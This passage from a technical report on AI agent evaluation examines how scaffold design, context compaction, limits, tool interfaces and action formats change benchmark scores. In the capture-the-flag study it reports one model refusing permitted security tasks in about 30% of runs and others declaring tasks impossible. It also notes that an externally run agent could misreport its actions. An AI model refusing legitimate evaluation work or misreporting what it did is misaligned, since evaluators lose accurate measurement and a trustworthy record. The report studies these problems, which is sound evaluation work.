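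A long trajectory can outgrow the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can read at once. By default `react()` then stops, and the run will probably fail. Evaluators can choose truncation instead, which removes roughly 30% of the conversation, or compaction. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction* page lists four basic methods:

- Native compaction uses the model provider's own compression service, which OpenAI and Anthropic offer.
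- Summary compaction has a model summarise the history and replaces the history with the summary.
- Edit compaction first clears old reasoning and then old tool results, keeping by default the reasoning from the latest turn and the three most recent tool results.
- Trim compaction drops older messages and keeps 80% of the conversation.

The recommended setting tries native compaction and falls back on a summary. All of these methods shorten only what the model reads, and Inspect keeps the full history. They can raise a score by letting a run continue, or lower it by removing information the agent still needs, such as a password it found earlier. A memory tool can reduce that risk, because Inspect can warn the model to save important details to a file before compaction.

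Inspect starts compaction at 90% of the context window. If it cannot determine a model's window size, it uses 128,000 tokens and starts compacting at 115,200. A model with a million-token window would then lose most of that capacity. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog*, a release of 9 October 2026 fixed a fault that also triggered compaction too early, by counting the reasoning of OpenAI models twice.

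### Limits

A stuck agent could run indefinitely, so evaluators set limits. When a run reaches a limit, Inspect scores whatever output exists instead of reporting an error. The UK AI Security Institute's *Setting Limits* guide notes that the result is nearly always "incorrect". The success rate therefore does not distinguish a model that ran out of budget from one that could not do the task.

| Limit | What it counts | How it can affect a score |
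|---|---|---|
| Messages | Everything in the conversation, including instructions and tool results | Reminders and wrong submissions use up room for actions |
| Turns | Model calls | A reply with five tool calls costs the same as a reply with one |
| Tokens | Input and output of every call, by default | Long tool outputs are expensive because the scaffold resends them |
| Time | Clock time | A slow or overloaded provider leaves less time for work |
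| Working time | Clock time minus waiting, for instance for a rate-limited provider | It can undercount, so a run may last far longer than intended |
| Cost | Money, at prices the evaluator enters | A price change alters how far the agent gets |

Token limits buy fewer steps than they appear to. The scaffold sends the whole conversation with every call, so if each round adds $c$ tokens, $n$ calls process about

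$$c + 2c + \cdots + nc = \frac{c\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. With 2,000 tokens per round, a limit of 500,000 allows 21 full calls, and doubling the limit to a million allows only 31. Compaction flattens this growth. Evaluators can also count only the tokens that the model generates, or give input tokens a lower weight.

Limits and other options can interfere with each other. For example, truncation removes old messages, so a conversation might never reach its message limit, and the agent could run much longer than the evaluator intended.

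### A capture-the-flag run, message by message

The security exercise in the UK AI Security Institute's *Tutorial* allows three submission attempts and 30 messages. Inspect blocks further model calls once the conversation reaches the message limit. The system prompt and the challenge take up two messages, and each round with one tool call adds two more, the model's reply and the tool's output. The fourteenth call therefore starts with 28 messages in the conversation, and a fifteenth would start with 30, so Inspect blocks it. This gives the agent 14 calls, enough for 13 actions and a submission.

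The run described at the start of this report needed only five calls and would have ended with 12 messages. If the agent submits two wrong flags first, each one adds about three messages, because a notice that the answer was wrong follows the tool's output. The agent then has room for about ten other actions, instead of 13, before its third and last submission.

The message limit also favours models that use fewer messages per action. Each time a model forgets to call a tool, its reply and the continuation message use up two messages, as many as one action would. A model that requests two commands in a single reply uses three messages, while requesting them in separate replies would use four. Two models with the same knowledge of security could therefore get different scores because of how they call tools.

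The full version of the exercise contains 78 of the 100 challenges in the InterCode benchmark and allows 50 messages by default, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *InterCode* page. The higher message limit raises the maximum number of model calls from 14 to 24.

### Custom solvers and outside agents

In Inspect, `react()` is one possible solver. A solver receives the current state of a task, including the conversation so far, and returns an updated state. In one example from the tutorial, a custom solver asks the model for the capital of Australia and lets it request a hint, which the solver adds before calling the model again. Evaluators can write more elaborate agents in the same way, such as one in which a second model criticises each step. They can run the same tasks with a different solver by changing one command-line option, and the dataset and scorer stay the same.

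Inspect also includes `deepagent()`, which builds on `react()` and adds planning, a memory tool and subagents that handle parts of a task. By default, it also retries refusals three times and turns on compaction, while `react()` does neither. Comparing the two with their default settings would therefore test several changes at once, and a gain might come from the retries rather than the planning.

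Evaluators can use Meridian Labs' *Inspect SWE* package to run commercial coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI inside the sandbox. Claude Code normally sends its requests to Anthropic's servers, but here it sends them to a small proxy server in the sandbox. The proxy relays them to Inspect, which calls the model under evaluation. Evaluators can therefore keep Claude Code as the scaffold while changing models, including to those from other companies.

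An agent connected in this way can differ from the product that people use. The UK AI Security Institute's *Agent Bridge* guide describes several reasons:

- Inspect discards the agent's own settings for temperature, output length and reasoning effort by default, because its developers may have chosen them for a different model. The evaluation's settings apply instead.
- Claude Code makes some background calls to a smaller model. Unless the evaluator arranges otherwise, the model under evaluation handles these too.
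- The bridge withholds web search unless the evaluator grants it, since the search would run at the model provider, outside the sandbox's network restrictions. Most agents in Inspect SWE do grant it by default.

`react()` runs its tools through Inspect, which logs each call and result. Claude Code runs its own tools, so Inspect has access only to what the agent includes in its requests to the model. An agent could misreport its actions in those requests, so the institute recommends a native agent such as `react()` when an evaluator needs a reliable record.

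### What 6,390 trajectories revealed

The UK AI Security Institute studied how models behave in such a loop by running a ReAct agent with nine models on 71 private capture-the-flag tasks. Each model attempted each task ten times, which gave 6,390 trajectories. The models came from two unnamed developers and dated from February 2024 to May 2025. The agent had Python, a shell, two tools for analysing compiled programs and a submit tool. It could submit any number of flags, and a run ended when it submitted the right one, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts.

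The researchers then looked for reasons to doubt those figures. They read failed runs from ten tasks, measured the length and composition of all the trajectories, and searched for phrases that indicate refusal. They also had GPT-4.1 label each agent message from ten unsolved and ten solved tasks.

The most serious problem was with model B4, which did almost nothing but decline to help in about 30% of its runs, usually by typing the refusal into the submit tool. The scaffold treated each refusal as a flag, reported it as incorrect and prompted B4 for another. These runs reached about 800 messages. B4 called the submit tool some 60,000 times across 710 runs, or about 85 times per run. The scaffold had no way to recognise refusals and no cap on submissions. The `retry_refusals` option would not have helped, because it responds only when a provider reports a filtered reply, and these refusals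 came from the model itself.

How much this lowered B4's score depends on how the refusals were spread across tasks. If B4 had refused at random in 30% of its runs, it would still have made several real attempts at nearly every task, and the share it solved at least once would hardly have changed. If it refused the same tasks every time, the evaluation didn't measure its ability on them. The second case seems more likely, because B4 hardly used the shell or Python on seven of the ten unsolved tasks that the researchers plotted. But no other model solved those tasks either, so B4 might have failed them even if it had tried.

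Models B1, B2 and B3 had a different problem. They called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, while the models that followed the format reliably did so in nearly 100%. Each message without a tool call triggered a continuation message, which used up tokens and cluttered the context. On unsolved tasks, these three models declared the task impossible, asked for more information or gave the user instructions in 20–60% of their messages. A1, B2 and B3 wrote longer messages as a run went on, and the long messages tended to come when they had stopped calling tools. The researchers thought better system and continuation prompts might have raised the rate of tool calls, but they did not test any.

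The researchers set reasoning to "high" for every reasoning model, but A3 and A4 still produced very little reasoning. The scaffold also left earlier reasoning out of later model calls, a practice that lowered performance in the DeepTool experiments described above. The study did not measure how either affected performance.

Every model successfully called every tool, and almost no calls were malformed. No run was short enough to suggest a lucky guess or a broken grader.

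The message labels for B5 showed almost no refusals on the tasks that GPT-4.1 scanned, but a keyword search found usage-policy warnings in 31% of B5's trajectories. The institute recommends checking results by several methods, actively looking for evidence that an evaluation has gone wrong, and publishing the findings with the score. It did not rerun the models with a modified scaffold, so it could not say whether they would have solved more tasks with these problems fixed, though it thought B4 might have scored much higher.

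### Is the simple agent hard to beat?

The UK AI Security Institute calls `react()` the baseline for judging more complex agents, and says it is surprisingly hard to hand-tune an agent that does better on a diverse set of tasks. *Agent Basics*, the institute's older page about the predecessor of `react()`, also said that the simple agent could frequently match or exceed custom scaffolds. Neither page gives measurements, so the claim rests on the developers' experience.

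In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) solved 95% of InterCode's challenges with what they called a plain agent design, many of them in only one or two turns. Two earlier teams had reached 29% and 72%. This shows that a simple design can do well on a benchmark after more elaborate work has left a good part of it unsolved. But Turtayev and colleagues also added a planning step, chose the prompts and tools, and allowed multiple attempts. They tuned their agent by hand for a single benchmark, and the comparison with earlier teams does not isolate the effect of the loop.

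The claim depends heavily on the phrase "diverse set of tasks". Someone who tunes a scaffold on one benchmark can fix the failures that occur there, but those fixes may be useless or harmful on other tasks. A specialised agent can therefore do better on the benchmark it was tuned for without contradicting the institute. The CORE-Bench result mentioned earlier, in which Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with Claude Code than in the other entries, is an example of a large gain on one benchmark. The section on alternative scaffolds examines such comparisons.

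Even if the claim is right on average, `react()` suits some models better than others. In the institute's own study, three models from developer A used the loop almost perfectly, while three from developer B often failed to call a tool. All nine models in the study ran in the same scaffold, but their scores still partly reflected how well each one fitted it.

The baseline also changes over time. The October 2026 release that fixed early compaction also changed the order of text and images in some prompts, and the developers warned that scores on tasks with images may shift on a rerun. A result from "the default ReAct agent" is therefore reproducible only if the evaluator reports the Inspect version and the options used.

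## Tools and action formats

In a ReAct loop, a model can act on its task only through the tools the scaffold provides, and the scaffold runs an action only if the model writes it in the expected format. An agent can therefore fail at a task that its model could solve. The tools may be unable to do what the task requires, or so awkward to use that the model makes mistakes or runs out of steps. The model may also write a sensible action that the scaffold fails to recognise. These problems need different fixes, but the success rate doesn't distinguish between them.

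### SWE-agent's commands

In early 2024, programming agents typically worked through software made for people, such as the Linux shell. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, suspected that this software suited models badly. A person can skim a long listing and ignore most of it, but a model has to process every line, and irrelevant text can distract it. The researchers kept the shell and added commands designed for a model:

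- **A file viewer** displayed 100 numbered lines at a time, with a count of the lines above and below. The agent could scroll or jump to a line.
- **Search commands** looked for file names or strings and returned at most 50 results. If there were more matches, the agent got no results, only a suggestion to search for something more specific.
- **An edit command** replaced a range of lines and then displayed the new version. A linter, a program that finds errors such as bad indentation, checked each edit. If an edit introduced a serious error, the scaffold discarded it, displayed the error and asked the model to try again.

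In one example, the agent changed four lines of a 3,093-line file with a single command. With only the shell, it would have had to rewrite the whole file or use `sed`, a text-substitution program that is cumbersome for multi-line changes and doesn't display the result.

The researchers tested GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. It solved 2.7% without any tools, when a retrieval program picked out relevant files and the model wrote a fix in one call. This is presumably the 2.7% that OpenAI cited. It solved 11.0% with a plain shell and 18.0% with SWE-agent. The average cost of a solved task was similar with the shell ($1.46) and SWE-agent ($1.67), so higher spending is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

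Yang and colleagues report a 10.7-point advantage for SWE-agent over the shell agent, but in that comparison only SWE-agent had a worked demonstration in its prompt. The advantage is 7.0 points when both have a demonstration and 9.0 when neither does. The shell agent could in principle have done anything that SWE-agent did, so the advantage came from making the same work easier. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) credits Yang and colleagues with the first experimental evidence that interface design matters.

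### What the ablations found

An ablation removes or changes one part of a system to measure what that part contributes. These results are for GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite:

| Part | Change | Solved (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | None | 18.0 | |
| Editor | No linter | 15.0 | −3.0 |
| Editor | No edit command | 10.3 | −7.7 |
| Search | No search commands | 15.7 | −2.3 |
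| Search | Results shown one at a time | 12.0 | −6.0 |
| File viewer | 30 lines at a time | 14.3 | −3.7 |
| File viewer | Whole file at once | 12.7 | −5.3 |
| Context | Full history kept, not only the last five observations | 15.0 | −3.0 |
| Prompt | No demonstration | 16.3 | −1.7 |

With 300 tasks, two scores in this range must differ by about six points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Only the difference from removing the edit command is clearly larger than that, and the difference from one-at-a-time search barely reaches it. The smaller differences may still be real, and a task-by-task comparison would be more likely to detect them, but the table alone is weak evidence for them.

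The one-at-a-time search imitated text editors such as Vim, in which a person steps through the matches until they find the right one. GPT-4 Turbo tended to step through every match, which could use up its budget or its context window. It scored 3.7 points lower with this tool than with no search commands, although the gap could be due to chance.

The linter was meant to stop a bad edit from leading to more bad edits. On the full benchmark, 51.7% of runs contained at least one failed edit. An attempt to edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failed edit. According to labels generated by GPT-4o, 23.4% of failures among unsolved Lite tasks came from a cascade of failed edits and 52.0% from fixes that were wrong or too narrow. Better editing commands might have prevented many of the cascades, but probably few of the wrong fixes.

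The researchers developed the interface for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3 Opus solved 13.0% of the Lite tasks with it, but they didn't test Claude 3 Opus with the plain shell, so its score doesn't show how much the interface helped that model.

### mini-SWE-agent

In July 2025 the SWE-agent team released mini-SWE-agent, a much simpler scaffold. According to SWE-bench, it has about 100 lines of Python and solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic had reported about 70% for the same model with its own scaffold.

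mini-SWE-agent has no file viewer, search commands or editor, only a shell. SWE-bench (2025) published the code of the original version with its GPT-5 results. The model must write its reasoning and then exactly one block containing a shell command. The scaffold finds the block by matching a text pattern. If it finds no block, or more than one, it sends an error message and the model tries again. Each command runs in a new shell, so a change of directory lasts only for that command. The agent finishes by printing a set phrase.

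mini-SWE-agent keeps some of SWE-agent's interface, mostly as instructions in a prompt that is less minimal than the code. The prompt recommends a workflow (read the files, reproduce the bug, fix it, test the fix) and gives sample commands for viewing numbered lines and editing with `sed`. When a command produces more than 10,000 characters, the scaffold sends the model only the first and last 5,000 and advises it to narrow its search. This serves much the same purpose as SWE-agent's limit of 50 search results.

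Newer models do very well with mini-SWE-agent. Its developers write on PyPI's *mini-swe-agent* page that many of the special tools of 2024 are no longer needed, and they report a score above 74%. Vals AI (2026), which tests models from many developers, used it to measure 97.0% for Claude Opus 5, 96.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Vals AI then stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores had nearly reached the maximum.

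These scores show that the best models can now solve almost all of SWE-bench Verified without an editor. They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar code. A model that scores 97.0% fails only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 that OpenAI found faulty. Passing those tasks is easier for a model that remembers the original fixes, and such a model also has less need to search and read files. Rerunning the 2024 ablations with a 2026 model on new tasks would be a better test.

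Simple terminal scaffolds have also become common for comparing models. Epoch AI reports that the DeepSWE leaderboard, which uses newly written tasks, runs all its current entries through mini-SWE-agent. The Center for AI Safety runs every model with Terminus 2, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Epoch AI reports in a newsletter post that changing the scaffold moves scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. The post doesn't name the scaffolds or settings that produced these differences. It refers readers to Epoch AI's June 2025 review of the benchmark, which was published before either model came out and doesn't contain the two figures.

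The review gives comparable gaps for older models. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, wrote that a good scaffold can raise performance by up to 20%, though their largest example is a gap of nearly 25 points. Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, collected two more cases by comparing developers' published scores with those on the official leaderboard. Vals AI reports results for two models that it ran in both mini-SWE-agent and commercial coding agents.

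| Model | Lower score (%) | Higher score (%) | Gap (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3, without custom scaffold | 70.2, custom scaffold | 7.9 | Brand and Denain |
| GPT-4o | 23, SWE-agent | 33.2, Agentless | 10.2 | Brand and Denain |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33, Epoch AI's scaffold | 57.6, Agentless | 24.6 | Brand and Denain |
| Devstral Small 2 | 56.4, leaderboard scaffold | 68.0, developer's scaffold | 11.6 | Mavrin |
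| gpt-oss-120b | 26, leaderboard scaffold | 62.4, developer's scaffold | 36.4 | Mavrin |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2, Factory | 82.6, mini-SWE-agent | 6.4 | Vals AI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.8, Claude Code | 88.6, mini-SWE-agent | 2.8 | Vals AI |

These gaps can't be attributed to tools alone. Agentless generates many candidate fixes and picks the best, so part of its advantage probably comes from extra attempts. The DeepSeek, Devstral and gpt-oss rows compare an independent test with the developer's own figure, so other settings may differ too.

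Vals AI ran both scaffolds itself, and the simple one scored higher both times, though the 2.8-point gap for Claude Opus 4.8 is small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.5 scored 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex, about the same as in Factory. But the commercial agents may have done less work. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $0.67 and took about two minutes per task in Claude Code, compared with $1.92 and more than nine minutes in mini-SWE-agent.

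A scaffold's name doesn't fully identify it. Vals AI measured 33.6% for gpt-oss-120b with mini-SWE-agent, almost eight points above the model's official leaderboard score, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. According to SWE-bench, results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable. Version 1 extracted commands from the model's text and set the temperature to zero where possible, while version 2 uses native tool calls and leaves the temperature unset.

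### Tools that the model expects

A missing tool is a more specific explanation for gpt-oss-120b's 36-point gap. In the leaderboard's logs, Mavrin found 860 calls to `apply_patch`, a file-editing tool that the scaffold didn't provide. OpenAI had trained the gpt-oss models to use this tool, and they kept calling it even when it wasn't available. When Mavrin added it, the failed calls stopped.

To find out which other tools the smaller gpt-oss-20b calls by default, Mavrin gave it 651 pieces of reasoning from agent logs without defining any tools, and recorded what it tried to call. The most common calls were to a shell tool, a directory-listing tool and `apply_patch`. Asking the model directly was much less reliable, because it named more than 170 tools, most of which it never called in the tests.

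Mavrin then defined the tools that the model had called. When the directory-listing tool was defined in the system message, gpt-oss-20b used it on 98.6% of prompts that asked it to explore a project, up from 29.4% with no tools defined. Defining the tools in the developer message, as OpenAI's documentation describes, didn't work reliably.

The last change was to the message format. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a format called Harmony, which has separate channels for reasoning, tool calls and final answers. Other scaffolds convert these messages to a more common format, which may distort them. With Mavrin's scaffold, which used Harmony directly, gpt-oss-20b solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified at high reasoning effort and 53.3% at medium, nearly matching OpenAI's published 60.7% and 53.2%.

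This is good evidence that the published scores were real and that a poorly matched scaffold can make a model score well below its ability. It doesn't show how much each change contributed, because Mavrin changed the tools and the format together and also retried malformed calls. At high effort, the scaffold also restarted runs that overflowed the context window. The full comparison used the 20-billion-parameter model, while the 26% on the leaderboard is for the 120-billion-parameter one.

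In 2024, SWE-agent's special tools compensated for what GPT-4 Turbo did badly in a shell. Developers now train models on particular tools, so unfamiliar ones can be a handicap. When Brand and Denain gave models SWE-agent's tools in 2025, some models often failed to call them, which ruined the run. Epoch AI now offers a shell, a text editor in Anthropic's style and a patch tool in OpenAI's style, partly because other developers often adopt these designs. Scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, but it changed the environments and token limits at the same time.

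### Text, native calls and code

A scaffold can accept actions in three main formats. Suppose a customer service agent needs to look up an order. In a text format, the model writes the request as part of its reply, and the scaffold searches the reply for it:

```text
Thought: I need to check the order before I can cancel it.
Action: {"name": "get_order", "arguments": {"id": "W104"}}
```

This works with any model that can follow the instructions. But the scaffold may reject an extra sentence, a missing bracket or a second action, even if the model made the right decision. GPT-4o's score of zero on ALFWorld was an extreme case of this.

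In a native tool call, the model requests a tool through a feature of its API, and the scaffold receives the tool's name and arguments as structured data, separate from the rest of the reply. Developers train models to use this format, and some servers can force the arguments to fit the tool's definition.

Native calls still depend on details outside the model. OpenAI's strict mode requires the definition to list every argument as required, so an optional argument has to accept an empty value, while Gemini supports only some kinds of definition, as Zhu and colleagues point out. The same tool may therefore need different definitions for two models. With an open model, the server may have to extract the call from the generated text, using a parser that often has to match the model. In that case a native call is also parsed text, but the parsing happens before the scaffold receives the reply.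 (The choice of API matters too, and the section on model access covers it.)

In the code format, the model writes a short program:

```python
for id in ["W104", "W105", "W106"]:
    order = get_order(id)
    if order.status == "pending":
        print(id, order.total)
```

One action here replaces three separate calls, and only the printed lines enter the context, which can save many tokens on long tasks. But the model commits to several steps before it reads any results. If a program cancels two orders and then crashes, the agent has to work out what has already happened. The scaffold also needs a safe place to run the code.

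These formats overlap. A shell command is a small program, so an agent that sends shell commands through native tool calls uses both formats. When mini-SWE-agent moved from text to native tool calls, the model still wrote the same kind of shell command.

### A small comparison on τ-bench

τ-bench comes with four scaffolds, which makes it easy to compare formats. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models in all four on the same 15 retail tasks. "Tool-calling" uses native calls, and "few-shot" adds demonstrations. "Act" and "react" use text, but only "react" asks for a thought before each action. The table gives the share of tasks solved, with the number in brackets.

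| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 (11) | 0.667 (10) | 0.667 (10) |
| Few-shot | 0.733 (11) | 0.533 (8) | 0.600 (9) |
| Act | 0.667 (10) | 0.600 (9) | 0.667 (10) |
| React | 0.533 (8) | 0.467 (7) | 0.400 (6) |

All three models did worst with "react". Their combined totals were 21 of 45 tasks with "react", 29 with "act" and 31 with native calls. Both "react" and "act" use text, so if the difference is real, the thoughts that "react" requires are a likelier cause than the text format. Strict parsing is an unlikely cause, because the conversation continues after a malformed call in "react" but ends after one in the native scaffold.

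The native scaffold runs the same basic loop as ReAct, so the table does not show that the ReAct loop is inferior. The "react" row tests only the 2022 format, with labelled thoughts and actions in plain text.

The sample, with 15 tasks and one trial per cell, is also too small for a firm conclusion. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, four tasks went better with the best scaffold than with the worst, and one went the other way. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance 37.5% of the time. The figure is 45.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 28.9% for GPT-4o. Across all the models, 15 comparisons favor the best scaffold and 5 favor the worst. That would happen by chance only about 4% of the time if the results were independent, but they aren't, because all the models worked on the same 15 tasks.

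Zhang and colleagues repeated one cell, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with native calls, without changing any settings. Its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867 because two tasks that had failed now passed. The temperature was zero both times, which reduces randomness in the model's output but didn't make the runs identical. The shift of 0.133 is two thirds of the model's 0.200 gap between native calls and "react". The researchers didn't rerun "react", so its score could be off by a similar amount in either direction. They present the results as estimates, not as a test of which scaffold is best. Several trials on all 115 retail tasks would be far more informative.

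### Finding the cause of a failure

A missing capability can make a large difference by itself. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, gpt-oss-20b scored 72.1% without tools and 90.4% with them, both at medium reasoning effort. An evaluator can check for this problem by asking whether any sequence of the available actions would solve the task. Zhang and colleagues found one task in ComtradeBench, their own data-extraction benchmark, that no sequence could solve. The agent had to submit 750 records in a single tool call, at about 54 tokens each, or roughly 40,000 tokens in total. The output limit was 6,000 tokens, or 12,000 for reasoning models, so no model could have submitted more than about 30% of the records. All six models tested scored close to zero, and the researchers left the task out of their main results. Comparisons between scaffolds need the same check because the agents may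 have different tools, as some did in the GAIA comparison in the next section.

When a task is solvable, the trajectories may show that the interface gets in the way. In another ComtradeBench task, GPT-4o always began by requesting page 0 from a service whose pages start at 1. The service rejected the request but flagged the error as temporary, which suggested that a retry might work. In 14 of 30 runs, GPT-4o eventually tried page 1 and solved the task. In the other 16, it repeated the same request and submitted nothing. The model is partly responsible, since it could have tried another number. An evaluator could measure how much the interface contributed by correcting the error message and rerunning the task.

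Actions lost to parsing are the easiest to detect if the log keeps the model's raw output. The evaluator can count the rejected actions and check how many had a clear meaning. Running the same output through a more tolerant parser would show which actions could have been saved, but only a new run would show whether the agent would then have succeeded.

The effect of a malformed action also depends on the scaffold. In mini-SWE-agent, it uses up one model call. Mavrin's scaffold retries up to ten times before it ends the run, and τ-bench's native scaffold fails the whole task at once. A model that makes one formatting error in every 50 calls would lose little in mini-SWE-agent but would fail about a third of 20-call tasks in τ-bench's native scaffold.

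## ReAct compared with planners, multi-role scaffolds and commercial coding agents

A ReAct agent decides what to do one action at a time. Scaffold designers have tried to improve on this by having the model plan first, adding a role that checks the work, or generating several candidate actions and running only the best. Claude Code and Codex, the commercial coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, keep a simple loop and add long prompts and extra tools. The evidence that these changes raise scores is mixed. In one experiment, the choice of scaffold changed a model's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points, while METR found no reliable difference between its own scaffolds and the commercial ones.

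### How the alternatives work

Suppose a ReAct agent has to work out how many years passed between the founding of two observatories. It might search for the first date, then for the second, find conflicting dates on two websites, and only then decide to consult a third.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compares ReAct with two designs that organise this work differently. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model first writes a detailed plan without using tools. The plan also restates the required answer format. The scaffold then gives the plan to the same model in a fresh prompt, and the model follows it with tools and replies with the answer. In the observatory example, the plan would list two searches and a subtraction. It probably wouldn't cover the disagreement between websites, because the model wrote it before searching. The executor can still improvise, but nothing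 prompts it to revise the plan.

In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, a planner writes a short list of next steps, an actor carries them out with tools and submits an answer, and a rater accepts or rejects the answer. If the rater rejects it, the rater gives a reason, the planner revises the plan, and the actor tries again. The same model plays all three roles under different prompts. The rater doesn't know the correct answer, so it can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. Its feedback is therefore less reliable than the scorer's verdict that Inspect's ReAct agent receives when it is allowed several submission attempts.

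METR's Triframe checks each action before running it. As METR describes it, an adviser suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions in parallel, and several raters compare the proposals. The scaffold runs only the highest-rated action. This should help most when a bad action does lasting damage, such as deleting a file, and least when it only wastes a search. Each action takes several model calls, so Triframe can use up a token budget quickly. METR built it for o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and considers it suited to reasoning models in general. The planner-actor-rater scaffold differs so much from Triframe that results for one don't carry over to the other. Starace originally called that scaffold "triframe-style" but dropped the name because of these differences.

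Codex is close to ReAct, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code also runs a simple main loop, but the model can start subagents to search a codebase or plan the next steps. Their prompts are much longer than those of METR's scaffolds and include instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic have tuned these agents for their own models, whereas METR hasn't tuned ReAct or Triframe for any model family.

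### Three scaffolds on 139 GAIA questions

Starace tested five models on the 53 Level 1 and 86 Level 2 questions in GAIA's public validation set, leaving out Level 3, the hardest. Each model was to try each question three times in each of the three scaffolds, for a total of 6,255 runs. All three scaffolds ran in Inspect, and GAIA's official scorer graded the answers. Starace published the predictions and analysis plan in May 2026, before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable comparison afterwards.

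A software fault on Anthropic's side ruined 314 runs. The scores below exclude those runs. The last column gives the gap between the best and worst scaffolds if the ruined runs are counted as wrong answers.

| Model | Level | ReAct (%) | Planner-actor-rater (%) | Planner-then-executor (%) | Gap (points) | Gap with ruined runs as wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 83.0 | 80.7 | 83.6 | 2.9 | 12.6 |
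| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 66.0 | 78.9 | 79.5 | 13.4 | 6.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 45.9 | 48.3 | 23.4 | 25.0 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 78.6 | 83.0 | 84.3 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 81.1 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 27.9 | 14.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22.1 | 9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26.2 | 20.2 |
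| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest of the ten gaps, at 28 points. At Level 2 it answered 56% of questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater. However, the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. The median gap is about 15 points, or 11 if the ruined runs count as wrong.

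GPT-5.5 hardly changed, and its 5.8-point gap at Level 2 could be due to chance. Starace's 95% confidence interval for that gap lies above zero, but this is weak evidence of a real difference, because the best of three scores minus the worst can never be negative. The interval for the direct comparison between planner-then-executor and ReAct runs from −1.6 to 13.2 points, which includes zero.

Starace correctly predicted that at least one model would have a gap of at least 10 points at Level 1, but wrongly predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. From Haiku 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.7, the gap shrank at Level 1 (25, 13 and 3 points) but not at Level 2 (26, 22 and 28). Opus 4.7 may have had little room to improve at Level 1, where it scored above 80% in every scaffold. Or a poor scaffold may hold back a strong model mainly on questions that need its full ability.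 Starace's data fit both explanations. The Level 1 pattern also depends on leaving out the ruined runs. If they count as wrong, Sonnet 4.6 has the smallest gap of the three at both levels.

Starace's other two predictions were about particular scaffolds. The first was that planner-actor-rater would beat ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1. At Level 2 it beat ReAct by 19 to 28 points for the Claude models, but the gains for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were too small to distinguish from zero. The second was that planner-then-executor would have a special advantage on questions with attached documents. It showed no such advantage, but only 16 questions had attached documents, too few for a good test.

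Haiku 4.5's low score with planner-then-executor is the most puzzling result. At Level 1, it scored about half of what it did with either of the other scaffolds. Haiku probably didn't fail from doing too little work, because it made about four tool calls per question with planner-then-executor and about six with planner-actor-rater, where it did far better. The difference in how it submitted answers is a more likely cause. In planner-actor-rater, the actor submits its answer through a tool and the rater checks the format. In planner-then-executor, the model's final reply is the answer, and GAIA's near-exact matching would reject a correct value with an explanation around it. Reading the answers marked wrong would show whether this happened. If it did, much of the drop reflects formatting and is weak evidence about planning.

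### How much of the gap comes from the loop?

Starace used Inspect's standard GAIA agent, unmodified, for the ReAct runs. All three scaffolds had a shell and Python, but the ReAct agent also had a web browser that it operated page by page, while the other two had a text editor and a web search tool. Any difference in results between ReAct and the other scaffolds could therefore come from the loop, the tools or both. Starace acknowledges this and treats the comparison between the other two scaffolds as the test of structure alone, because they shared a tool set.

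In that comparison, Opus 4.7's gap at Level 2 shrinks from 28 points to 1.3, and Sonnet 4.6's from 22 to 3.5. Both scaffolds gave these models a planning step and a search tool, while ReAct gave them neither, so either or both could have produced the gains. Structure still made a difference for two other models at Level 2, where Haiku 4.5 did 26 points worse with planner-then-executor than with planner-actor-rater, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did 11 points better.

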